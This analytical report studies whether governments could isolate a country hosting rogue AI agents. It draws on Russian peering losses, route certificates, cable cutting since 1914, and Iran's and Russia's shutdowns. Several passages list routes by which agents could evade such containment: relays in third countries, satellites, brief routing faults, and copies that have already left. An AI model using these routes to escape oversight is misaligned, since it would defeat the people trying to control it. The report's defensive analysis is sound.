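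Ukrainian companies fell from 20% of the foreign suppliers in April 2021 (about 40 companies) to 3.2% in October 2023 (about five). If 157 is the right total, their departure accounts for most of the overall decline, and Russia kept nearly all its other foreign suppliers.

The fall in peering extended beyond Ukrainian networks, which accounted for only 5.61% of the foreign peers at the start. Chatzivasileiou writes in *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War on Peering Connectivity and Internet*, a summary for the Internet Society, that the decline "aligns with" the sanctions. But some networks withdrew before the invasion, too early for the sanctions to be the reason. Between October 2021 and January 2022, 133 foreign networks, including 86 Ukrainian ones, left Russian exchanges and other peering sites. That was 18 times the average for the other periods. The researchers attribute these early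 departures to bad relations and preparations for a possible war.

Losing a thousand peers leaves nearly every destination reachable, though over slower and more expensive paths. *The Slow Death of the Russian Internet*, from the Swedish research institute ISDP, describes isolation caused by the Kremlin rather than by lost peers. The Kremlin has been blocking foreign platforms, including Telegram, which has 100 million Russian users, and the VPNs that people use to get around the blocks.

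### Revoking registry records and certificates

Persuading carriers one at a time is slow. The regional registries might seem to offer a shortcut, because every network depends on their records.

A registry could deregister the haven's networks, but this would not by itself remove any routes. Routers do not check registry membership, so the haven could keep announcing its addresses until carriers acted on the change. RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, has so far not done this. In 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to withdraw Russian members' right to use their addresses. Chatzivasileiou and colleagues explain that RIPE NCC treats addresses as economic assets under EU sanctions law. Sanctioned members cannot acquire or transfer addresses, but they can keep using the ones they have.

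Certificates affect routing more directly. The holder of a prefix can use its certificate to sign and publish a route origin authorisation (ROA), which names the AS entitled to announce that prefix. A network that checks ROAs treats an announcement as valid if the AS matches, invalid if the only ROAs for the prefix name a different AS, and "not found" if the prefix has no ROA. Networks that check usually discard invalid routes but accept "not found" ones, because many legitimate networks have never published an ROA.

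Revoking the haven's certificates would achieve very little, because its routes would change from valid to "not found" and carriers would still accept them. To make the routes invalid, the registry would have to publish a new record that authorizes another network to announce those addresses or bars every network from announcing them. Operators check certificates because they trust the registries to record accurately who holds which addresses, and some would probably stop checking if a registry used certificates to cut off a country.

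Two mishaps suggest how well carriers could cut off a country by rejecting its routes as invalid. On 28 March 2022 the Russian company RTComm announced a block of Twitter's addresses globally for about 45 minutes, apparently while trying to block Twitter at home. Twitter had published an ROA, so other networks could recognise the announcement as invalid and drop it. Madory notes that Twitter fared much better than when the same block was hijacked during Myanmar's coup a year earlier. The faulty certificate that made North Korea's routes look invalid in 2025 had a less consistent effect, because several large carriers dropped the routes and others did not. A deliberately faulty certificate could make some of the largest carriers reject a haven's routes without any order from their governments, but the haven would remain reachable through carriers that did not check whether routes were valid.

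A coalition would also need authority over the registry that serves the haven. RIPE NCC is in Amsterdam, within reach of Dutch courts and EU sanctions. The registry for Africa is in Mauritius, and the one for Asia and the Pacific is in Australia.

### What a list of networks misses

Any carrier that rejects the haven's routes needs a list of the haven's networks. The obvious starting point is the country code that a registry attaches to each AS, but this code is an administrative record and can differ from where the machines are. *Internet Identifiers in time of war* identified 54 networks whose code changed from Ukraine to Russia between February 2022 and November 2023. Thirty-seven of those changes came while RIPE NCC was revising how it assigns the codes, so they don't necessarily mean that the networks moved or changed hands. Chatzivasileiou and colleagues counted 29 networks that went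 from Russian to Ukrainian codes over a slightly longer period. Russia has about 5,100 networks, so changes on this scale would affect only 1% or 2% of a list. A haven's networks might change codes more often, though, because they would have a filter to escape.

Occupied territory creates harder cases. Madory reports that in June 2022 all the internet providers in the Ukrainian city of Kherson switched to Russian transit through a company that had carried Crimea's traffic since 2014. A carrier that rejected every path containing a Russian network number would have cut off Ukrainians living under occupation.

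A government that expected rejection could have its carriers register networks under foreign companies or lease blocks of addresses from holders abroad. The coalition could add these to its list once it found them, but the list would always be somewhat out of date. The neutral carrier in the example, AS 64507, could also carry the hosting company's traffic under its own number and addresses. The hosting company would then look to the large carriers like any other customer of AS 64507, and blocking the addresses it used could also block other customers who shared them.

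The day after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, someone on a North American network operators' mailing list asked whether refusing Russian route announcements would improve the health of the internet. Tulyev (2022), in *Russian aligned ASNs?*, writing from a Ukrainian network's email address, replied that if sanctions took away the Russians' addresses, the Russians would all reappear behind a few Chinese ones. The remark was wry and had no data behind it, but the technique behind the idea, address translation, is how most homes and offices already share one address among many devices.

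An AI agent would need much less connectivity than a whole population does. If it could reach one rented server in a third country, that server could relay its messages to the rest of the world, and the packets would carry an address from the third country. Route rejection can't stop this unless the third country's carriers also refuse the haven's traffic, or everyone else refuses traffic from those carriers.

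### Who could compel carriers in other countries?

To make AS 64507 drop the haven as a customer, a coalition would first have to show that AS 64507 was still serving it. Public routing data would reveal this if the haven's AS numbers appeared in the path, but not if AS 64507 had replaced them with its own. The coalition would then need a threat that outweighed the value of the contract, the obvious one being to refuse all of AS 64507's traffic.

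The largest carriers are well placed to make such a threat. Madory describes a small group of carriers, including Cogent, that exchange traffic with one another for free and pay nobody for transit. Smaller carriers pay them to reach the whole internet. If governments ordered these large carriers to drop any company that served the haven, a carrier in a neutral country would risk its own connection by serving that one customer. The five carriers that Kentik saw supplying Rostelecom in 2022 came from four countries: the United States, Sweden, Italy and Britain. Each of those governments would have to decide to give its own companies the order, and the companies would lose revenue to competitors elsewhere.

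Governments that control major banks could also make it hard for a neutral carrier to receive the haven's money. Madory expected that Russian telecoms companies might struggle to pay foreign suppliers as they lost access to the financial system. However, the haven could pay in other currencies or through intermediaries.

After Ukraine's request, a group of internet specialists proposed part of the system that a common list would need. Their Internet Sanctions Project would publish live feeds of the addresses, AS numbers and domain names of sanctioned organisations. Networks could load a feed into their routers and block everything on it. The project aims to preserve civilians' access, and it cannot force any network to use the feeds.

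The closest thing to compulsory refusal is an American proposal aimed mainly at Chinese carriers. On 30 April, the telecoms regulator, the FCC (2026), announced that it was considering whether to bar carriers from interconnecting with companies on its national security list that lack its authorisation. The ban could extend to data centres and points of presence, the sites where carriers install equipment to connect to other networks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026). The proposal goes well beyond what any government demanded of Cogent or Lumen. But if the rule covered only sites on American soil, carriers could still connect with the listed companies in Frankfurt, and if it covered only direct links, the traffic could pass through a third carrier.

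The VON Coalition (2026), an American internet communications group, agreed that the listed companies should need specific approval to operate in the United States, but called the proposed interconnection ban overly broad and legally doubtful. China Unicom's American subsidiary warned that the ban would "fracture" a critical part of the global network, according to *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (Qi, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In November the regulator took a narrower step, voting to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American phone numbers, according to *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026).

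China Unicom has an interest in the outcome, but it points out in its filing that Chinese carriers are the main gateways for traffic between the United States and China. A threat to drop a small neutral carrier is believable because the large carriers would lose little by carrying it out. If the carrier still serving the haven were Chinese, dropping it would cut off much of the coalition's own connection to China.

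## What has cutting undersea cables achieved, from 1914 to today?

A government that cannot persuade foreign carriers to refuse a haven's traffic might consider cutting the cables that carry it. The closest precedent is Britain's cutting of German cables in August 1914. Germany lost its direct telegraph lines to the Americas within a day but kept sending messages by other routes throughout the war. Most cable damage today is accidental, and countries with several cables have usually stayed online.

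### The plan and the first night

Britain prepared the operation in peacetime. In 1911 a subcommittee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated military strategy, considered the role of cables in a future war, according to the Naval Submarine League's *German Special Submarine Operations During WW I*. The committee also calculated that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa, Bruton reports in *British cable telegraphy in World War One*. In 1912 the committee approved plans for the Post Office, under the navy's direction, to cut all of Germany's main international cables, as the naval historian Boyd explains in *The security of subsea cables*.

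Britain declared war at 11 pm on 4 August 1914. A few hours later the Post Office cable ship Alert left Dover without a naval escort. Only one man on board, a Post Office superintendent, knew the purpose of the trip. The crew dragged hooks along the seabed to catch each cable, then hauled it up and cut it. They had cut four cables by morning and were struggling with a fifth in worsening weather when destroyers approached. The destroyers turned out to be French, and their crews cheered.

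Barbara Tuchman's history *The Zimmermann Telegram* and many later accounts credit a different ship, the Telconia. Tuchman relied on an interview with a retired naval officer decades after the event, whereas archival records name Alert. The 1912 plan also points to Alert, because it gave the job to the Post Office, and Telconia belonged to a private company. Ashdown's *CS Alert* (2021) dates the cuts to 5 August, and accounts that place them on the opening night of the war describe the same trip.

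The five cables all started at Emden, on Germany's North Sea coast. They were probably the five Emden cables listed in the 1919 peace treaty. Of the treaty cables, one ran to Vigo in Spain, one to Brest in France, one to Tenerife, and two to the Azores, where other German cables continued to New York.

### The year it took to cut the rest

After Alert's trip, the famous part of the operation, Britain needed another 13 months to deal with the rest of the network. In the weeks after that trip, it cut six cables between Germany and Britain, as Fairclough (2020) recounts in *The Ethical Challenge of Information Warfare*. On 12 August HMS Triumph shelled the German station on Yap, a Pacific island where cables from Shanghai, Guam and the Dutch East Indies met. By May 1915 British forces had put Germany's radio stations in Africa out of use.

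Britain had the most difficulty with German equipment in neutral countries. The United States and Liberia agreed to stop Germany from using its stations on their territory, but Spain, Portugal and Brazil refused. Britain then cut the German cables inside those three countries' territory. According to the Naval Submarine League, one cut near the Azores took place in November 1914, and the cable ship Transmitter cut the line to Brazil off the Liberian coast in September 1915.

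Britain could ignore these refusals because the cables ran through seas it controlled. To cut a land line between Germany and a neutral neighbour, it would have had to send troops.

### Germany's remaining routes

Germany still had a powerful radio transmitter at Nauen, near Berlin. According to *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (2019), the German Colonial Office had invested heavily in wireless before the war, and the British cuts seemed to confirm its fears. In 1916 Germany began building a worldwide radio network, with partner stations planned in Argentina, China and Mexico.

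Fairclough describes how Britain stopped all three. With Japan's help, it used diplomatic pressure to block the project in China. The release of intercepted telegrams from the German envoy in Buenos Aires damaged Germany's relations with Argentina, which dismantled its station. In Mexico City, after diplomacy failed, a Royal Navy captain secretly destroyed the vacuum tubes the station needed to amplify Nauen's signal.

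Neutral governments carried some of Germany's most sensitive messages. Sweden sent German diplomatic telegrams among its own, and the United States let Germany use an American diplomatic line because it hoped this would help peace talks.

Historians differ on how much the blockade achieved. Fairclough argues that it kept Germany from winning allies, raising money abroad and directing a worldwide war. Evans, in *Der Weg ins Freie*, finds that wireless let the German government get around the blockade and send news to places its telegraph service had barely reached, especially East Asia. The two views are compatible because radio restored much of Germany's reach but gave it little privacy. This didn't matter for news bulletins, which were meant for everyone, but it did matter for orders to embassies, which the enemy could overhear.

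The economic effect is harder to judge because Britain was also blockading German shipping. A German firm that could not place an order in New York probably could not have received the goods either. *Happy 100th birthday, information warfare* (Hamilton, 2014) makes a more secure claim, that Berlin had trouble communicating abroad for the rest of the war, even with many of its own embassies.

### What interception and censorship added

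Britain was well placed to read the messages that Germany sent by other routes. In 1914, British companies and the British government had roughly 145,000 of the world's approximately 300,000 nautical miles of undersea cable, and Germany had about 23,000, according to *The German Submarine Cables and United States Diplomacy, 1914-1927* (1967). Boyd notes that once Germany had to use neutral countries' cables that crossed British territory, Britain could demand copies of everything sent on them.

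The best-known result was Britain's interception of the Zimmermann telegram. In January 1917 the German foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the war, with Texas, New Mexico and Arizona as the reward. He considered sending the offer by submarine, but there was no time. According to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, the telegram went from Berlin to Copenhagen on 16 January, then by undersea cable to Newcastle, on to London, and across the Atlantic to the German embassy in Washington, where it arrived on 19 January. Room 40, the British navy's codebreakers, read it on the way.

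Britain passed the text of the telegram to the American government, and newspapers published it in March. President Wilson cited it when he asked Congress for war on 2 April. Many historians consider the telegram critical to America's entry, but Fairclough thinks it mattered less and that the main cause was the sinking of American merchant ships.

The cable cuts helped push the Zimmermann telegram onto a line that Britain had access to, but Britain also needed people who could break the code. If the cuts had isolated Germany completely, there would have been no telegram to intercept.

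Every warring government checked press telegrams, and the big European news agencies spread propaganda disguised as reporting. With the German cables cut, war news that reached the United States by cable came largely over lines that Britain or its allies could censor. American companies had leased most of the Atlantic cables, but the lines came ashore in Britain, where the government could delay or stop any message. George Odell, an American journalist quoted in the 1967 history, complained in 1921 about mutilated news and long delays to press dispatches. German radio bulletins gave neutral newspapers another source, so Britain never had a complete monopoly on war news.

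It is unclear how much of this Britain intended. The Naval Submarine League describes a plan to force Germany to send messages over British cables or by radio, where Britain could intercept them, while Boyd describes a plan to isolate Germany. The 1967 history argues that the motives were not purely military, since the Allies showed no intention of returning the cables.

### Why Britain's cables recovered and Germany's did not

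Germany attacked British cables too. On 8 September 1914, the cruiser Nürnberg destroyed the Fanning Island relay station on the Pacific cable between Canada and New Zealand. According to a New Zealand government record, *Interruption of Pacific Cable*, the link south to Fiji was working again on 23 September and the link north to Canada on 6 November. In the meantime, New Zealand sent its messages over another British company's cables. Three days after the raid, its prime minister complained to his Australian counterpart about a reported surcharge of fourpence a word.

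In November the cruiser Emden landed about fifty men at the cable station in the Cocos Islands, in the Indian Ocean. Bruton reports that the staff had laid a fake cable, which the Germans cut. The Australian warship HMAS Sydney answered the station's call for help and destroyed the Emden. By 13 November the cable company had reported that service was fully restored.

Germany had more success against Russia. German ships cut cables in the Baltic and the Black Sea and left Russia with no direct cable to Britain or France until Britain laid new ones around northern Norway. From 1915, German submarines also towed grapnels over British cables. Their crews often could not tell whether they had cut a cable or only moved it, and one submarine on a training exercise cut a cable belonging to Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Boyd adds that Germany at first spared the Allies' Atlantic cables because it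 judged that cutting them would harm its own communications as much as theirs.

Britain restored its cut cables while Germany's stayed out of service, because Britain controlled the sea and most of the world's equipment for cutting and repairing cables. A haven that could repair its cables, or hire someone else to do it, would recover from a cut as Britain did.

The peace treaty then made Germany's loss permanent. The US State Department's *Annex VII* reproduces the list of cables Germany gave up, and notes that the Allies credited Germany with about 53 million gold marks towards its reparations. American delegates argued first for returning the cables to Germany, then for putting them under international control, but failed both times. Under a 1927 agreement, a French company used parts of the Emden and Azores cables for its own line to New York. France never repaired the line from Liberia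 to Brazil, and the three cables from Yap lay unused.

Britain cut German cables again in September 1939, but by then shortwave radio had replaced cable for most long-distance messages, so the cuts mattered less.

### How modern cables break and how long repairs take

Fibre-optic cables have since made the seabed important again. Fishing gear, anchors and other accidental causes damage undersea cables 150 to 200 times a year, according to *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026). Away from the coast, a typical cable is no thicker than a garden hose, and a ship can break one by dragging its anchor. A saboteur can do the same, which makes deliberate damage hard to prove.

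To find a break, engineers send a pulse of light down the fibre and time its reflection. A repair ship hooks and lifts each end of the cable in turn, joins a spare length between them and lowers the cable again. The joining is fairly quick. Most of the delay comes from waiting for a ship, permits, spare cable and good weather, and Boyd says a repair may take several weeks.

Only about 22 ships in the world can do this work. That is enough for ordinary accidents, but several breaks at once can leave cables waiting in a queue. Recent cases vary widely:

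| Place and date | Damage | Effect on traffic | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonga, January 2022 | International and domestic cables, after a volcanic eruption | Country isolated | Five weeks for the link abroad, almost 18 months for full service |
| Vietnam, February 2023 | Five international cables | Slow service, but the country stayed online | Nine months for full service |
| Red Sea, February 2024 | Three cables, probably by the anchor of a ship hit by a missile | About a quarter of traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East affected, by one carrier's estimate | Several months |
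| Baltic, November 2024 | Two cables, one between Finland and Germany and one between Lithuania and Sweden | Little that users noticed | Less than two weeks |

Tonga had one international cable, while the Baltic countries had many other routes. The Red Sea repairs took longer than the Baltic ones mainly because repair ships had to work near a war and needed permission from the authorities in Yemen.

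Smaller incidents follow the same pattern. In October 2026, faults on cables to Singapore and Hong Kong slowed the internet in the Philippines, but the operator PLDT rerouted most of its affected traffic, according to Status Is Down's *Philippine submarine-cable outage slows internet; PLDT reroutes most affected traffic* (2026). In Syria, which has fewer alternatives, damage to one cable between Tartous and Alexandria, Egypt, severely disrupted service across the country, according to Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*.

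To isolate a well-connected country, an attacker would have to cut many cables at nearly the same time. Britain has about 40 undersea fibre-optic cables today, according to Forces News, close to the 49 telegraph cables the committee counted in 1911. But eight of the 40 leave from one beach in Cornwall.

Preventing repairs to cables might be easier than cutting them. A repair needs a ship with a trained crew, an owner willing to send it and an insurer willing to cover it. Nikolich and Gallo point out that much of the Pacific depends on three repair operators, one of them a Shanghai company majority-owned by a state-controlled Chinese company, and that China could decline to send its ships in a conflict. A coalition could likewise refuse to repair a haven's cables after an accident. This would be less provocative than sabotage, but the coalition would have to wait for an accident, and the haven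 might hire a Chinese ship.

### Neighbours, land lines and satellites

Many modern cables serve a string of countries. In one common design, a main cable runs along the seabed and a branch leads from it to each country. Cutting the haven's branch disconnects only the haven, but cutting the main cable also breaks the path between countries on either side of the cut, and any country with no other route goes offline. In another design, the cable comes ashore in one country and continues from there to the next, so the neighbours' traffic passes through the haven's landing station. The Red Sea damage slowed connections in East Africa, the Gulf and South Asia, although none of those regions was involved in the incident.

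Land links to China, Laos and Cambodia help explain why Vietnam stayed online in 2023 even though so many of its sea cables were damaged. Land lines are also easier to repair, because a crew can drive to the break.

Satellites leave a smaller gap. They gave Tonga some service while its cable was out, though far too little for normal use. That might be enough for a single AI agent, since a dish that uploads 20 megabits per second could send a one-terabyte file in four to five days. Satellite services often depend on cables themselves, because a ground station has to pass its data on to the rest of the internet. In spring 2026 Britain, Norway and the United States disrupted an exercise in which Russian submersibles rehearsed an attack on the two cables to Svalbard, the Arctic islands that house one such station. A satellite can avoid this weakness by sending the haven's data down to a station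 in another country.

### How far 1914 carries over to rogue AI

Britain led the world's cable industry in 1914, and its Post Office had its own cable ships. No government has a comparable position today. CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resilience Faces Growing Threats From Aging Fleets and Concentrated Ownership* describes growing private ownership, ageing repair ships and fragmented international oversight. The United States has had no government repair ship since the navy retired the Zeus in 2025. A coalition would have to rely on private companies or military vessels, and some of the cables it cut would probably belong partly to companies from its member countries.

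Britain was also at war, so it could shell a cable station, sabotage a transmitter in Mexico and cut cables in neutral territory, and it accepted the anger that followed. A coalition acting against a haven in peacetime would have much less legal and political freedom, and each neutral country it offended could become another route for the haven's traffic.

The biggest difference is that a coalition would probably learn less from an incomplete cut than Britain did. Britain had a chance to read every German message that moved to radio or a neutral cable, so the remaining routes were valuable to it. Rogue AI agents could use modern encryption, and a coalition could then see that data was moving but probably not what it contained. A coalition might still leave one line open to watch for the agents, but it would risk letting them escape through it.

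Germany's warships abroad are a closer parallel to copies of an agent that have already left the haven. They kept operating after Berlin lost its cables. The Nürnberg raided Fanning Island five weeks after Alert's trip, and the Emden reached the Cocos Islands two months later.

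## How completely have governments cut off their own countries?

Iran has probably gone further than any other large country in cutting itself off from the internet. Twice in 2026 its government reduced foreign traffic to less than 1% of normal, and the second time it kept most of its 90 million people offline for almost three months. A coalition would not control a haven's gateway, so it could hope to match Iran's results at best, roughly speaking, except on the lines that Iran deliberately left open, where the coalition might do better.

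Governments used a blunter method at first. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's internet providers withdrew their routes from the global routing table, and the country eventually became unreachable. This method can also harm the government, because a network without a route loses its whole foreign connection, even if it belongs to a ministry or a bank. Libya's shutdown during the same wave of uprisings lasted nearly six months (Madory, 2026, *Iran's Internet Blackout*), though Libya then had about a fifteenth of Iran's present population.

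### How Iran's method changed

The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) can disconnect most Iranian operators without their help, because it runs the main gateway. After the January 2026 shutdown began, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found 98.7% fewer machines visible from abroad at state telecoms companies, 95.5% fewer at commercial providers and 94.4% fewer on mobile networks. The drops would probably have varied more if each operator had acted on its own.

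Control was less centralised in November 2019, when a sharp rise in fuel prices set off protests and the government took the country offline from the evening of the 16th to the morning of the 21st. Before the shutdown, 85.1% of the prefixes allocated to Iran appeared in the global routing table. The share was still about 85% on 17 November, then fell to 62.3% on the 20th and 54.7% on the 21st, a loss of about 440 prefixes. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by the Georgia Tech monitoring project IODA, describes route withdrawal as the main method. But most of the routes disappeared after the blackout had begun, which suggests a mixture of methods. IODA also saw providers use different methods at different times.

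In autumn 2022, during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in custody, Iran's government imposed a curfew on mobile data. It shut down the three largest mobile networks from 4 pm to about midnight on 13 consecutive days, roughly 100 hours in all, according to Filterwatch's *IRAN* (2026), a technical analysis by an Iranian digital rights project. Fixed lines kept working, and their traffic rose during the curfews.

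Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka group Iran's nightly internet curfews of 2022 with its two shutdowns of 2026, because 80–88% of the country's prefixes stayed in the routing table in both years while TIC null-routed the traffic. The evidence is much weaker for 2022, because their readings for that year were taken at about 3:30 am Iranian time, after each night's curfew had ended. IODA, which monitored continuously, detected a small dip in announced routes during the curfews.

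The clearest change came in June 2025, during Iran's war with Israel. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) traces the disruption to a central gateway at the border, which blocked some protocols, slowed others and returned false DNS answers. Iran's internet routes stayed in place. Estimates of the fall in traffic range from about 90% to 97%. Some foreign services came back in less than a day because the government had begun to let approved traffic through.

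| Shutdown | Main method | Domestic services |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 November 2019 | Some routes withdrawn, other traffic blocked | Mostly working |
| 21 September – 3 October 2022, evenings | Mobile networks shut down | Working on fixed lines |
| June 2025, about four days | Filtering at the gateway | Working |
| 8–25 January 2026 | Null-routing at the gateway | Badly disrupted, returning from about 17 January |
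| 1 March – 26 May 2026 | Null-routing at the gateway, with more exceptions | Working |

### The night of 8 January 2026

The first shutdown of 2026 began on the twelfth day of nationwide protests. The Supreme National Security Council ordered TIC to carry it out, according to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026). At 3:12 pm local time, TIC began to withdraw its routes for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems, and almost all of Iran's IPv6 address space soon disappeared from the routing table. Few people would have noticed, since IPv6 carried less than 1% of the traffic into Iran by Madory's measure. Filterwatch thinks this was meant to push users onto the older system, IPv4, which Iran's filters are better at inspecting.

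Iran's IPv4 traffic began to fall at about 8 pm and had almost stopped by 10:15 pm. Even TIC, a state company with one dominant gateway, needed more than two hours to stop nearly all of it. At 10:30 pm TIC also disconnected from some of its foreign transit suppliers and all of its peers. By then those links had hardly any traffic left to carry, and most of Iran's IPv4 routes stayed up through the suppliers it had kept.

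According to Madory, Iran's government kept the routes so that it could make exceptions for chosen users, which would have been impossible if it had withdrawn them all, as Egypt did.

The order seems to have met some disagreement even inside Iran. The government removed the chief executive of Irancell, one of the big mobile operators, and public reports suggested that he had resisted the shutdown. Industry insiders told Filterwatch that he had only disagreed about how to carry it out. Either way, the government could replace him with somebody who had ties to the defence ministry. A coalition would have no power to replace a reluctant executive at a carrier in a neutral country.

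Service returned in stages. Text messages came back on 15 and 16 January, domestic apps on 17 January, and Google Search on 17 or 18 January, but most of the foreign internet remained inaccessible. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date the end of the shutdown to 25 January, while Aceto and colleagues date it to 18 January, when some traffic reappeared. On 12 February traffic was still at 58.9% of its earlier level because the government had kept many services blocked.

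### What stayed connected from February to May

Iran shut down its internet again on 28 February, within hours of the first American and Israeli air strikes. Madory (2026), in *Internet and Airstrikes*, reports that most traffic stopped at 9:36 am local time and some of the rest less than five hours later. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date the start to 1 March, because their scan data show only partial enforcement the day before. They count 86 days until service returned on 26 May. Traffic data show more directly when people lost their connections, so 28 February is probably the better start date.

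This second shutdown lasted much longer than the first, but more traffic got through. Almost nothing crossed the border in the first ten days of the January shutdown, because Iran did not yet have a broad system for making exceptions. It had one by the end of February. Traffic was below 1% of normal in mid-March and grew over the following month to orders of magnitude above the January level. Scans from abroad found fewer machines at the low point of the second shutdown (about 10,000 to 11,000) than at the low point of the first (about 19,000). This is compatible with the higher traffic, since a phone on a privileged connection can send and receive plenty of data without answering a scan.

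Officials, state media and government supporters had "white" SIM cards with unrestricted foreign access. A government spokesperson said in March that access was for people who could "carry the voice of the government further". State news outlets had also posted abroad throughout the January shutdown, and one government adviser gave high-quality video interviews to foreign broadcasters. On 14 April the government officially introduced a paid tier called Internet Pro for approved businesses and professionals, according to IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026). Its SIM card cost over 2 million tomans, and buyers had to prove their identity.

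Some machines in data centres and operators' networks also remained reachable. Between 22 March and 6 April, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found about 2,500 persistently visible machines at the mobile operator MCCI and more than 1,200 at the hosting company HostIran, all behind TIC's gateway. They attribute most such machines to infrastructure rather than ordinary users. A machine that answered a scan may not have been able to send data freely, but a rented server at a hosting company is one of the likelier places for a rogue AI agent to run.

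Other traffic did not pass through TIC at all. The video company SabaIdea received traffic for 5 of its 15 prefixes through CDN77, a British content delivery network, and those five stayed reachable from abroad. CDN77 shares the addresses among sites around the world, so TIC could not discard all traffic to them at its own gateway. This is one of the few gaps that outsiders could close more easily than Iran could, because a coalition could ask CDN77 to drop SabaIdea.

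The block could also fail by accident. On 12 March, service returned for about 40 minutes on Iran's largest fixed-line network, apparently because of a routing fault. That could be long enough for a program with a fast connection to copy an AI model out of the country.

Iran's government also had police powers that a coalition would lack. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) describes text messages from a sender called "POLICE" that threatened to block people's phone lines and prosecute them if they kept trying to reach the foreign internet. In mid-March the government reportedly began cracking down on users with privileged access who shared it with others. A coalition could not find or punish people in the haven who helped an agent communicate, and the haven's government might itself be helping the agent.

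### The National Information Network

Iran could keep its foreign links closed for so long partly because it had built a domestic network, the National Information Network (NIN), which connects Iranian users to Iranian services without sending their traffic abroad. The NIN carries banking sites, messaging platforms, online shops and the ride-hailing app Snapp.

In 2012, Madory and the researcher Collin Anderson used servers inside Iran to map an early version of the NIN. They found that Iranian networks were routing traffic to one another using addresses that begin with 10. Companies and households everywhere use such addresses internally, but the public internet does not carry traffic to them. An Iranian computer with one of these addresses could therefore exchange data with computers on other Iranian networks, but nobody abroad could connect to it. This traffic needs no foreign routes,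 so it can continue after all of them are gone.

Most Iranians kept their access to the NIN in 2019 and in June 2025. But in the first phase of the January 2026 shutdown, Filterwatch's *Total Blackout* (2026) reports, the government cut off the NIN, the privileged SIM cards and even landlines. *Total Blackout* treats this as part of a calculated operation, while Project Ainita, a digital rights group that IODA cites, thought it looked rushed. The loss of the privileged SIM cards supports Project Ainita's view, since the government had no obvious reason to disconnect its own supporters.

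The NIN may not have failed everywhere, however. Filterwatch's later report describes a messaging app that served hundreds of thousands of people, and possibly millions, over domestic equipment that stayed up during the blackout. Neither IODA nor Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka could observe the NIN from outside, so what anyone knows about its loss comes mainly from people in Iran. (Filterwatch's summary also gives a figure of 3% for domestic devices that still responded. That figure comes from IODA's probes, which test whether devices answer from abroad, and a device could fail that test and still work perfectly well inside the country.)

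The NIN stayed active from 28 February, and Iranians could use domestic services and a few approved foreign ones, such as Google Search. The messaging program DeltaChat had servers inside the country, so people could communicate securely without a foreign connection.

A data centre in Tehran that still had electricity could therefore have run AI agents through most of the second shutdown. Those agents might have reached Iranian customers, banks and other data centres over the NIN. Agents that relied on a model hosted abroad would have lost access to it. If the January reports are right, a government can also shut down much of its domestic network for about nine days, but a foreign coalition would not control the equipment needed to do that.

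### Russia's sovereign internet

Russia has spent years preparing for a cutoff that it says other countries might impose. Its 2019 "sovereign internet" law aims to route traffic through state-controlled points and create a national DNS, so that the Russian internet can keep working if foreigners disconnect it, according to a 2021 agency report carried by TechCentral. President Putin said in June 2019 that Russia had to guard against other countries switching off servers that Russia did not control. Carnegie Endowment's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Reveal the Cost of Russia's "Sovereign Internet" Campaign* (2026) explains that the national DNS includes Russia's own copies of the root servers.

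The law also made operators install devices that inspect traffic and can slow or block it. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls these devices, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). Roskomnadzor first used them in 2021, to slow down Twitter. Russia, unlike Iran, has dozens of border carriers, and the devices help the regulator block traffic in all of their networks without first forcing it through one state company.

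Russia has tested the system several times, but the early results are hard to judge. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia 'Successfully Disconnected' From World Wide Web in Tests* (2021), the Russian news site RBC reported that a test between 15 June and 15 July 2021 was successful. Unnamed industry sources told RBC that the test had covered physical disconnection.

The next well-known exercise took place in July 2023, on the night of the 4th to the 5th according to RBC's sources, who say it tested how the Russian internet would cope with complete disconnection. Realnoe Vremya's *Russia tightens control over the internet* (2025) reports that Roskomnadzor called it a success, but that four of the largest carriers (Rostelecom, MTS, MegaFon and Beeline) would not confirm this. Scientific American's *Russia Is Trying to Leave the Internet and Build Its Own* reports that the test seemingly failed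 and caused outages. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2023), a weaker source, says it interfered with communications on the national railways. Even if everything had worked, the test would have been undemanding, because it was brief and happened before dawn, when a fault would do the least harm.

A regional test in December 2024 is better documented. On 6 December the provider Ellco told customers in Dagestan that service was restricted from 4 pm because Roskomnadzor was practising disconnection from the foreign internet, according to www1.ru's *Roskomnadzor disconnected part of Russia from the foreign Internet in test mode* (2024). The test also covered Chechnya and Ingushetia, and in Dagestan it lasted nearly 24 hours. People lost access to YouTube, Google, WhatsApp and Telegram. Most VPNs also failed, though the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda told reporters that some still worked.

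Some domestic services broke too. The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test 'sovereign internet'* (2024) reports that some services of Yandex, a Russian internet company, went down. The internet freedom campaigner Mikhail Klimarev, quoted in Global Voices' *Shutting down the net* (2025), said that some video surveillance had gone offline and banking systems had stopped. Roskomnadzor said it wanted to find out whether key services would keep working under deliberate interference from outside. In these three regions not all of them did, perhaps because some Russian services still relied on something abroad, or because the filters blocked more than they should have.

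The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, suspected that the government may instead have wanted to practise cutting the three regions in the Caucasus off from Telegram, because they have Muslim majorities and a recent history of unrest. The test would have served either purpose. It showed that Roskomnadzor could disconnect a region for a day, but the result is a poor guide to what would happen in Moscow, where far more businesses and computers depend on the network.

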